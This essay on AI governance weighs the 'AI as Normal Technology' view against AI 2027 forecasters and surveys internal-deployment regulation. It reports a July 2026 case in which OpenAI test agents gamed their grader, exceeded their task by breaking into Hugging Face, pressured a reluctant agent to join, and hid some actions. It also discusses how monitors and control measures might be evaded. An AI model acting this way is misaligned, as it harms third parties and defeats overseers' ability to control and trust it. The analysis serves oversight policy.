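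If premises 1 and 2 are true, no regulator is watching when the danger arises. If premises 3 and 4 are also true, the program's other defenses would not make up for this. Someone can accept the argument without thinking a catastrophe is likely, as long as they find one plausible enough to justify some oversight of developers. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risk is speculative is therefore a stronger objection to strict oversight than to mild oversight.

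### Why laboratories matter more than hospitals

The AI Futures Project presented much of this case in its July 2025 reply to the essay. It considers the AI laboratories, the government and the military the decisive adopters. A laboratory faces few of the obstacles that slow a hospital down. Its staff are skilled at using AI, few regulations apply to it, and it can put a new model to work almost at once. It also has a strong reason to hurry. Altman has said that perhaps nothing about advanced AI is as significant as its use to speed up AI research.

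The group has weaker evidence about government. In 2025, four popular chatbots proposed a formula similar to the one behind new US tariffs, which led several news outlets to suggest that officials had used a chatbot to set them. The government denied it. That year the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The contracts show that it planned to use AI, but not what it planned to use it for.

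Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. The AI Futures Project appreciates their openness about this but thinks the analysis therefore omits the central part of any arms race. The US military depends on models from civilian companies, so military competition could stop the government from restraining those companies. Although an essay can reasonably set military AI aside, a government that adopts the program would have to address it.

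### Self-improvement can be gradual and still fast

In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there would be no sudden jump, but says a gradual process can still be fast. It gives the example of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the next, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". Similarly, a quantity that doubles every three months grows without jumps but is 16 times as large after a year.

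The two sides also disagree about how much experience AI needs. "AI as Normal Technology" uses the example of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. The AI Futures Project responds that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some manage passably after 10 or 20 hours. On this view, the cars learned slowly because current AI needs far more data than people do, and future AI might not. The comparison is imperfect, since a teenager has already spent many years watching things move, but it shows that two decades is not a fixed minimum.

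Some experiments would remain slow even for an AI that learned quickly. A drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond, and societies limit experiments on people. These limits apply much less to research on AI itself, which is done mainly on computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that research progress is also limited by researchers crowding around popular ideas. They cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas had more trouble breaking through in fields that published more papers. The AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen in AI research but prefers direct measures of algorithmic progress, which it says show the field advancing very quickly. The citation study is a reason to doubt that more AI-written papers would bring proportionally more progress, but it does not rule out a rapid increase in what AI can do.

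### Whether control is enough without alignment

The AI Futures Project supports AI control, meaning safeguards around a system, such as monitoring and restricted access. It expects control to work while AI is near human level and to allow time for better solutions to be found. It accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

The group's doubts concern more capable systems. In ordinary computer security, defenders can assume that a spam filter is not secretly helping spammers and that criminals have limited resources. An intelligence agency, however good its computer security, still has to worry that an employee might be a foreign spy. The group thinks a very capable misaligned system would be more like the spy, so developers would need to make sure that a system had no goal of working against them.

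Misalignment also weakens the idea of using AI for defense, because the attackers' and defenders' systems might cooperate with each other if both are misaligned. In the worst ending of AI 2027, American and Chinese systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal instead. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that defense might be possible if only some systems were misaligned, but it worries that alignment is hard enough for all of them to fail in the same way.

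The objection depends on AI becoming much more capable than people assisted by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will, and they think people are already close to the limit at tasks such as forecasting elections. The AI Futures Project replies that earlier observers would have placed the limit too low. Professional pundits might have looked unbeatable in 1980, but researchers later identified superforecasters who did better, and then found ways to combine many people's forecasts. This history shows that apparent limits can move, but not how far AI will exceed them, and the group admits that forecasting is one of the more plausible examples of a task near its limit.

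### What happens before release

Companies and evaluators have concentrated on testing models before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that these tests suit products that mainly endanger their customers, such as cars and children's toys, but are less suitable for a model that can do harm while it is still inside the company.

Internal systems often have fewer restrictions than the products sold to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which companies use for research and which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do, even if it is built on the same model.

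Outsiders also learn much less about internal systems. When a company releases a product, customers complain, journalists investigate and researchers test it. Outsiders get no such evidence about an internal system unless the company or an employee discloses it.

Companies can also change internal systems without creating a new version that would prompt a test. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change looked important. This strongly supports premise 2, although it doesn't prove that any company has a dangerous system. A health or transport regulator would have no way of knowing if one did.

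### Regulating the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose rules that apply to a company because of its size or activities. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. The amount is only an example. They count five to ten US firms at the frontier, so a regulator could concentrate on those few firms, and startups would face no new duties.

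Critics think rules about how AI is used would miss the most worrying risks, which may arise during training. A customer usually can't detect that a model is deceptive, let alone correct it. Placing a duty on customers makes little sense if the danger is that the model will blackmail them.

Rules about particular models can also miss capable ones. SB 1047 used training computation to determine which models it covered. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models. It worked partly by using more computation on each answer, which a training threshold does not measure.

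Some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models could also be dangerous only when used together, such as one that can carry out complex tasks but lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker one that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a frontier developer to a bank, whose products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, whereas a drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of something its maker does later.

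The proposal leaves open what the companies would have to do. At the mild end, they would disclose their tests, security arrangements and risky internal uses. They might also have to appoint a chief risk officer or hire outside auditors for dangerous decisions. At the strict end, the government would license and continuously inspect laboratories as it does nuclear plants, which would conflict with the program. Ball and Ramakrishnan endorse only "meaningful transparency requirements of some kind", which Narayanan and Kapoor also accept.

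The program could treat frontier laboratories as another sector, with their own regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor want risks controlled as close as possible to the point of use, and when a developer deploys a model internally, that point is inside the company. On this reasoning, a laboratory should answer for how it uses a model that writes code and starts training runs, just as a hospital should answer for how it uses a sepsis alarm.

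Companies might try to avoid the $1 billion trigger by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already deal with this kind of evasion, and that it would be obvious among so few firms. A harder problem is that developers who spend less could eventually build dangerous systems without reaching the trigger. They admit that they have no very good answer to this, but they would support massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Regulation of large developers would then supplement resilience rather than replace it.

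Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, is more doubtful about regulating development at all. He thinks regulating applications at home is broadly feasible, but that frontier development across the world poses a verification problem that earlier dual-use technologies did not. This is a serious objection to a treaty, but a weaker one to disclosure rules for domestic companies, since their government can demand records and question their staff. Such rules would not, however, reach a laboratory abroad.

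### The program's answers

The most direct answer is to deny premise 1 by arguing that AI's risks appear when people deploy it, not while they develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor restate this claim in their September 2025 guide. Whether the answer succeeds depends on what counts as deployment. If deployment means only public release, the claim is wrong, since one of OpenAI's internal prototypes took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If it also includes internal use, the claim may be right, but then deployment begins inside the laboratory, where sector regulators have no role.

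"AI as Normal Technology" denies premise 4 by arguing that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that greater capability automatically brings power, because a brilliant system with no money, network access or authority can do little. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to find ways around such limits, for example by influencing officials to remove red tape. Even without superintelligence, the limits are weakest inside laboratories, where companies deliberately give AI access to code and computers.

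The expectation that AI systems must earn trust in small tasks before they are given important ones also challenges premise 1. In an example from the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important.

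The AI Futures Project points to xAI's chatbot Grok as a counterexample. In July 2025, an update that the group calls untested led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" on X. The company briefly took it down, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The episode shows that embarrassing failures don't always lead to the careful redesign assumed in the paperclip example. It doesn't show that a company would hand over something more dangerous as carelessly, because a chatbot is not a critical system.

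Testing a system on small tasks is a good way to discover that it lacks common sense, but it is much less reliable for catching a system that recognizes a test and behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders have advantages of their own, which is another way of denying premise 4. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, supervise it with simpler and more reliable AI, and use better AI to detect deception. Society would also have several layers of protection outside the developer.

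These advantages are real, but most of them are available only to the developer. Nobody else can inspect an unreleased model or decide which systems supervise it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that how useful it is to look inside a model depends on the model's design and on investment in the necessary research. Their answer to premise 4 therefore works only if developers use their advantages well, and without some oversight nobody outside the company could tell whether they do.

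A better reply to premise 2 is that the program accepts transparency rules for developers. If the rules cover internal deployment, officials can learn about a dangerous system before it becomes a product. But disclosure alone would not stop a company from running the system.

The program does least to answer premise 3. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the defenses society builds against misuse, such as more secure infrastructure, would also protect it from misaligned AI. That is plausible for an escaped system that behaves like a skilled hacker, but it does not address a permanent loss of control, from which nobody could recover or learn. When discussing accidents, they acknowledge the related problem that a very powerful company might do enormous damage before its poor safety record put it out of business. They propose preventing such concentrations of power, but spreading AI among more companies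 would also create more places where an accident could begin.

### What the two teams agree on

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with three AI 2027 authors and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The article grew out of a workshop that July, where the participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

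The article lists 11 points of agreement. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and can do almost everything they do faster and more cheaply.

| Both teams agree that | Remaining disagreement or qualification |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI | AI 2027's authors think it may stop being normal somewhat earlier |
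| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Whether developers can build it in a laboratory or need slow feedback from the world |
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much these scores reveal about real work |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, such as booking a flight | Whether such failures will last much more than ten years |
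| AI will be at least as important as the internet | Whether far more powerful AI will soon follow |
| Alignment is unsolved and needs more research | Whether other controls can manage strong AGI |
| AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems | AI 2027's authors might allow it later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| Developers should disclose their safety measures and undergo independent audits | None stated |
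| Governments need the expertise to follow AI's development | None stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| Rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would lead to superintelligence |

Narayanan, Kapoor and the three AI 2027 forecasters all expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. But the AI 2027 forecasters gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, all later than their estimates when they published the scenario, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

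The agreement on audits covers more than how AI is used. The article calls for independent auditors to evaluate systems regularly "as they are trained and at the end of training", which would bring outsiders into a company before it had a product. It also supports stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside researchers. Both teams want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to give none enough power to cause a catastrophe. They count data centers and technology companies, as well as nuclear weapons, as critical systems.

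On secret self-improvement, Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of premise 1. They expect a shortage of real-world data and other outside limits to slow self-improvement. But they agree that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic, and that information about capabilities, safety methods and incidents should reach people outside the company quickly. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

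The article says governments should watch for a secret burst of self-improvement, but not what they should do if they find one. AI 2027 predicts that most controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman, which would be a strong reason to give officials the power to stop a developer. Narayanan and Kapoor could support mandatory audits and still oppose giving officials that power in advance.

### What frontier laws already require

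In July 2025 the AI Futures Project counted no US laws about catastrophic misalignment. California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. Both apply to large frontier developers and explicitly cover the internal use of models. Illinois has since joined them, bringing the number of states with laws on frontier safety frameworks to three, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by ARI, an American advocacy group that wants federal rules.

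The table follows the analysis that Kwon and Casper published in January 2026.

| Law | Main duties that reach internal use | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Assess catastrophic risks, send officials a confidential summary every quarter, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | No register of developers, and no definition of "extensive" internal use |
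| New York RAISE Act | Assess the same risks, send quarterly summaries, report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state | No whistleblower protection, and the same undefined term |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Manage serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents | Detailed model reports are due only when a developer puts a model on the market |

The state laws require developers to consider whether a model might evade human oversight during internal use, which is the danger in premise 1. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act also seems to cover internal deployment, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but nobody has tested this reading.

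These laws do not let officials check much of what companies tell them. California and New York ask for summaries but not the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find no independent way to verify the summaries. Companies also largely decide for themselves when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. A misleading summary might go unnoticed until something went wrong.

The laws also do not require a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks of frontier AI. ARI complained in mid-2026 that no proposal did either, and that each of the three leading developers had weakened or worked around its own commitments in the previous two years. Publishing a safety plan makes such changes easier to notice but doesn't prevent them.

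A 2025 federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, shows how easily a law can miss internal use. It would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request, and would bar those who did not comply from deploying their systems. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. As Kwon and Casper point out, a company could run a powerful internal system for years without officials knowing to ask about it.

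The US executive branch has also been considering a self-regulatory organization for AI, according to Lawfare. Its rules would have the force of law for every frontier developer. Developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The organization would regulate companies directly, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. Critics fear that the industry would capture the organization or that its rules would stifle development.

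Kwon and Casper describe several ways to close the gaps. Duties could begin when a company relies on a system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards, whatever the company calls that use. The company could keep records of each change and let inspectors examine them under confidentiality rules, as companies in other high-risk industries do. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both measures as forms of transparency. A minimum standard for companies' precautions would go further than the transparency exception in their 2025 essay. But it would need less justification under Kapoor and Narayanan's test because the burden would fall on the company whose system creates the danger.

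## Holding developers responsible when agents escape a test: the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The test fell outside regulated sectors such as medicine and transport, so no sector regulator had a rule that covered it. OpenAI, their developer, was the only organization using the agents. This makes the attack a hard case for a program built mainly on rules about how AI is used, and it led Narayanan and Kapoor to revise part of their view.

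### The attack and the warnings before it

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. To see their full ability, it switched off safeguards that its products have and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

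Many of these agents had tasks that may be impossible. OpenAI says its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the work, but they wrongly believed that an automated grader would check how they got them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. They ran code on 41 of its servers and took passwords, some private data and four private collections of code, but none of this improved their scores.

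OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Shut nothing down |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to the evaluation and its message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
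| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of a shared service | Took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert led back to the evaluation | Stopped the evaluation and, on 20 July, linked it to the Hugging Face attack |

The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. On 8 July agents reached the internet again. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

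Other incidents have since come to light. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behavior, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic has also had loss-of-control incidents.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that alignment failed, and OpenAI's analysis of the training supports it. Training sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for probing systems outside their task, and both behaviors became more common during runs that helped produce the main model in the attack. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it had no authority to attack Hugging Face, and another agent that gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Many people in AI safety expect such incidents to become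 more common and more damaging as agents grow more capable and learn to hide their reasoning.

Security practitioners mostly blame OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. It would be a weak excuse for OpenAI to say that its agents exploited previously unknown flaws, because security teams are supposed to expect such flaws and put several independent barriers in an attacker's way. But few security teams have had to contain hundreds of agents that share every discovery with each other.

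In their September 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor combine the two explanations. They agree with the security practitioners that the incident was mainly a security failure, and that known methods of AI control would have prevented it. But they don't think decades-old security methods will be enough for more capable agents, so they want much more investment in control. They expect extra money to do more good there than in alignment, which has received most of the attention so far.

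OpenAI's own tests support the view that safeguards could have helped prevent the July breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses, which reads the reasoning that models write down as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, using the software setup and written instructions from its coding product cut the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of the original rate. OpenAI ran these tests after it knew what to look for, so they probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked.

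The need to measure a model's full ability explains only some of the missing safeguards. To test hacking, developers have to turn off a filter that blocks it, but they can keep a monitor that alerts staff.

However, controlling agents does not remove the cause of their behavior. If training rewards agents for breaking rules, they may also break them wherever monitoring is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor give a good explanation of how OpenAI could have stopped this attack, but a weaker one of why so many agents took part.

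### What Narayanan and Kapoor revised

They concede that their 2025 essay paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also concede that AI's progress at hacking surprised them because they had underplayed "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be far better at some tasks than at others.

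The first two mistakes are connected. The essay relied partly on market pressure to encourage control, but OpenAI never intended to sell the prototype that led the attack, so customers could not reject it. Companies need some other incentive to be careful with systems that have no market.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the incidents also support their continuity hypothesis. The agents were still far from causing serious harm when their misbehavior became widely known, and they were bad at hiding it. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, not just automated graders.

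The safety community replies that visible failures don't show that people will catch hidden ones. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Unnoticed incidents can't be counted, and KQED observes that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others may also have had similar incidents without revealing them.

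The dates support this reply. The first message on the board appeared on 12 May, and OpenAI did not understand what its agents had been doing until late July, even though the agents made little effort to hide from people. Agents that tried harder to hide could presumably have continued for longer. The case is good evidence that clumsy agents get caught before they do great harm, but it is little evidence that skilled ones would be.

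It is also unclear whether this counts as a loss of control. The Indian Express suggests reserving the term for agents that have their own aims, resist shutdown or repeatedly get past the barriers around them. These agents were trying to pass their test, and OpenAI could stop them once it decided to. But despite the repairs, they were back on the internet a day after testing resumed. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the repairs were not a serious attempt at containment, since the people in charge of the repairs did not know about the message board.

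### Liability for what agents do

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, including during internal development and testing. A legislature would write the rule and courts would apply it.

Existing criminal law fits the case badly. KQED quotes a commentator who would "likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". Such an act would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, but that law punishes people who break in intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in.

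Negligence fits better. SC Media's *Humans are the real AI risk*, a commentary for security professionals, proposes holding AI vendors responsible for foreseeable failures they chose not to address, without requiring their systems to be perfect. Under such a rule, a court would probably focus on OpenAI's decisions on 27 June and 7 July to let testing continue despite clear warnings. If the people making those decisions had expected the company to pay for any break-in, they would have had a strong reason to wait.

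Proving who caused the harm was unusually easy in this case, because OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had left behind, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Proving this will often be harder. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who warns that an agent may divide a task among thousands of other agents, so that nobody can easily reconstruct who did what.

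Weinstock and two colleagues propose treating AI somewhat as medieval English law treated dogs. They would classify a system by how dangerous it is and whether someone can be held responsible for it. They call a dangerous system under human control a "pit bull". It needs close regulation, but it has an owner who can be held liable. A model on its developer's own computers clearly has an owner, no matter how many agents it runs as.

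Liability could fail when the harm is either small or catastrophic. Hugging Face suffered limited damage, so compensation alone might be too small to change how a large developer behaves. After a catastrophe, the damages could exceed the company's assets. A commentary in SC Media proposes letting insurers price the risk, which could make a careless company pay higher premiums before anything went wrong, but insurers have little experience with such incidents to guide their pricing.

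Companies might also disclose less if each disclosure helped someone sue them. A liability law would therefore work better alongside a duty to report incidents, with penalties for staying silent.

### Investment in AI control

Narayanan and Kapoor want funding for research into better control methods, for turning existing methods into tools companies can use, and for the organizational changes needed for companies to adopt them. They think AI control should become both a profession and part of everyone's job, as cybersecurity has. Developers would have to do most of this work themselves. Governments could pay for research that benefits the whole industry, and liability would give companies a reason to use the results.

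OpenAI already had some of these tools. It monitored the written reasoning of models that its staff used for coding, but mostly not that of models in research tests. Since the attack, it has aimed to monitor all work in which a model has access to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

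Such a monitor might have prevented the July breach, but only if staff had acted on its alerts. On 27 June, staff received an alert and traced it to the right evaluation, but they let it keep running. The new rule matters more than the new monitor because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure.

Monitoring may also become less reliable. It works well now because the models tend to write down what they are doing, including their attempts to deceive the grader. If later models learn to reason covertly, the same monitoring will catch less. Scale is also a problem, since METR had so much material that it delegated much of its analysis to AI agents it describes as "often-unreliable". Singh adds that a reviewer can understand one agent's task perfectly and still miss that its discovery helped another agent.

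Stronger barriers can fail too. In August, OpenAI described stricter limits on internet access for its research systems, and less than a month later another of its agents got past an internet filter. This is a reason to doubt that companies can quickly solve the problem by spending money, although one such failure doesn't discredit control, which is supposed to have several layers.

### Standards for how companies are run

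Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing norms of organizational governance would also have prevented the attack. They want such standards to be a key way to pace frontier development, by ending the companies' habit of moving fast and breaking things. A company that had to show its safeguards were working before it continued would need to slow down only when the evidence was poor.

Singh describes one such standard, which might require a company's safety team to assess findings from both research and security staff before the company restarted an evaluation after an incident. The team could demand further changes or refuse permission, and the company would have to record its reasons. He draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, which describes how each decision to proceed made the next problem easier to accept.

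This remedy best fits what went wrong. OpenAI's staff had most of the relevant facts by early July, but nobody with the power to stop the evaluation had all of them. A safety team reviewing the restart on 7 July would have asked what had happened in May and June. It might still have approved the restart, but it would have known that the agents were communicating.

A company could adopt such rules voluntarily, and OpenAI says it is clarifying who may stop and restart an evaluation. But voluntary rules are easy to weaken. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities defines a "critical" level at which the company had pledged to pause development. Several experts told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that the attack appeared to show its models had already reached that level. Because the policy is voluntary, OpenAI decides whether they are right.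 A legislature could instead require developers to meet a standard written by someone else, and give a regulator the power to check that they do.

Even a legal standard could become a formality if the safety team reported to the people who wanted the restart. Outside investigations would help reveal whether that had happened. METR has proposed independent investigations of the root causes of serious incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the company's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. For the July attack, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove most kinds of non-public information from what they published. METR says nothing important to its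 conclusions was removed, except where it notes otherwise.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of METR's report, wants investigators to have the same access and independence as the US board that investigates air crashes, and wants the law to require this if companies refuse. This would fit the program well because it would produce evidence without making developers get permission to build a model.

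### "Rogue" agents and the official inquiries

How people describe the attack can affect whom they blame. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that terms like "rogue" present a company's decisions as a machine's independent acts. They count 64 days between OpenAI's first observation of the problem in May and 29 July, when it found a last version of the research models still running. They want investigators to start with managers' decisions, because an inquiry that starts with the model's behavior may end up producing the company's defense. The report behind their article comes from the Princeton center that Narayanan directs, so it is not fully independent support for his position.

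Petra Molnar, a lawyer at York University's Refugee Law Lab, told The Indian Express that companies describe a system as autonomous and surprising after a spectacular failure, but as a tool that somebody misused after a mundane one. She says both descriptions shift responsibility away from the company, which she calls "responsibility laundering".

The critics are right that OpenAI is responsible for its choice of tasks, safeguards and restart date, even if it could not predict what each agent would do. But Nguyen and colleagues go further when they write that model outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". No one at OpenAI decided that the agents should form a group and study the grader. To prevent a repeat, engineers need to know why the agents did so, and they can learn that only by studying the models' behavior and training. An inquiry can examine these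 as well as OpenAI's decisions.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. This gives investigators a good reason to ask whether OpenAI fired them for speaking up, though it doesn't prove that it did. It also shows why the program's whistleblower protections have to cover work that never becomes a product.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, by 3 November 2026 a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the individual attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida had opened inquiries into the attack. Unlike METR, officials with subpoena powers can demand internal records about who approved the restart on 7 July and what those people knew.

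Before the attack, some security experts had said that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would make policymakers act, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor say one test of their own framework is whether the public reaction changes how companies behave. The inquiries are part of that test. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened the Senate inquiry as chairman of his subcommittee, but he will lose that position when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and his successor will decide whether to continue it.

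## Watching for signs that the program should change

In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor tell policymakers to "improve their readiness to change course if the trajectory of AI changes". They do not explain how a government would recognize such a change or what it should do next. For each possible sign, officials need to know what to measure, who will measure it, what level calls for a response and what that response will be.

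### Thresholds people have already proposed

Narayanan and Kapoor name several indicators but rarely say what level would call for a change. They call the adoption rate of new AI applications "a key metric to track", and they oppose restricting hacking tools only as long as the offense-defense balance stays as it was. Their clearest tests are their predictions about how well AI will forecast events and persuade people to act against their own interests, though they admit these predictions still need to be made more precise. The persuasion test is also hard to run, because they object to experiments in which participants give up very little, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity, and researchers can't ethically try to talk people into serious harm.

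Narayanan and Kapoor are unlikely to choose a level of AI capability as a trigger for changing the program. In the subtitle of a May 2025 essay, they wrote that no capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts". That fits their view that AI affects the world through deployment, but it gives a government little help with secret AI self-improvement inside a company, which they agree could be catastrophic.

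Others have proposed thresholds for this danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require a report on any internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" such research. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, suggests no numbers but wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to set thresholds after consulting companies and outside evaluators.

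### How much AI research AI already does

In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure is for August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. Anthropic's own model did the grading, and a share of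 tasks doesn't show how much each task matters to the final result.

OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), saying it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is also a company's assessment of itself. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

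An outside test gave a less impressive result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The test covered only two papers, and the main agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the models Anthropic was using internally by the autumn.

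The Institute for Progress cites a more favorable experiment, in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. They improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers managed 23% in a similar time. The results may differ because Anthropic measured success with a score that the models could improve, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked experts to judge the quality of the research.

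### Whether research has become faster

The pace of AI improvement is a better trigger for changing the program than the share of tasks that AI leads, because automating many tasks does not necessarily speed up progress. The best evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

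The estimate depends heavily on the method. The table combines figures from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' overall judgment | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
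| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | Varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that adds other companies' models | 1.4 times | Not given |
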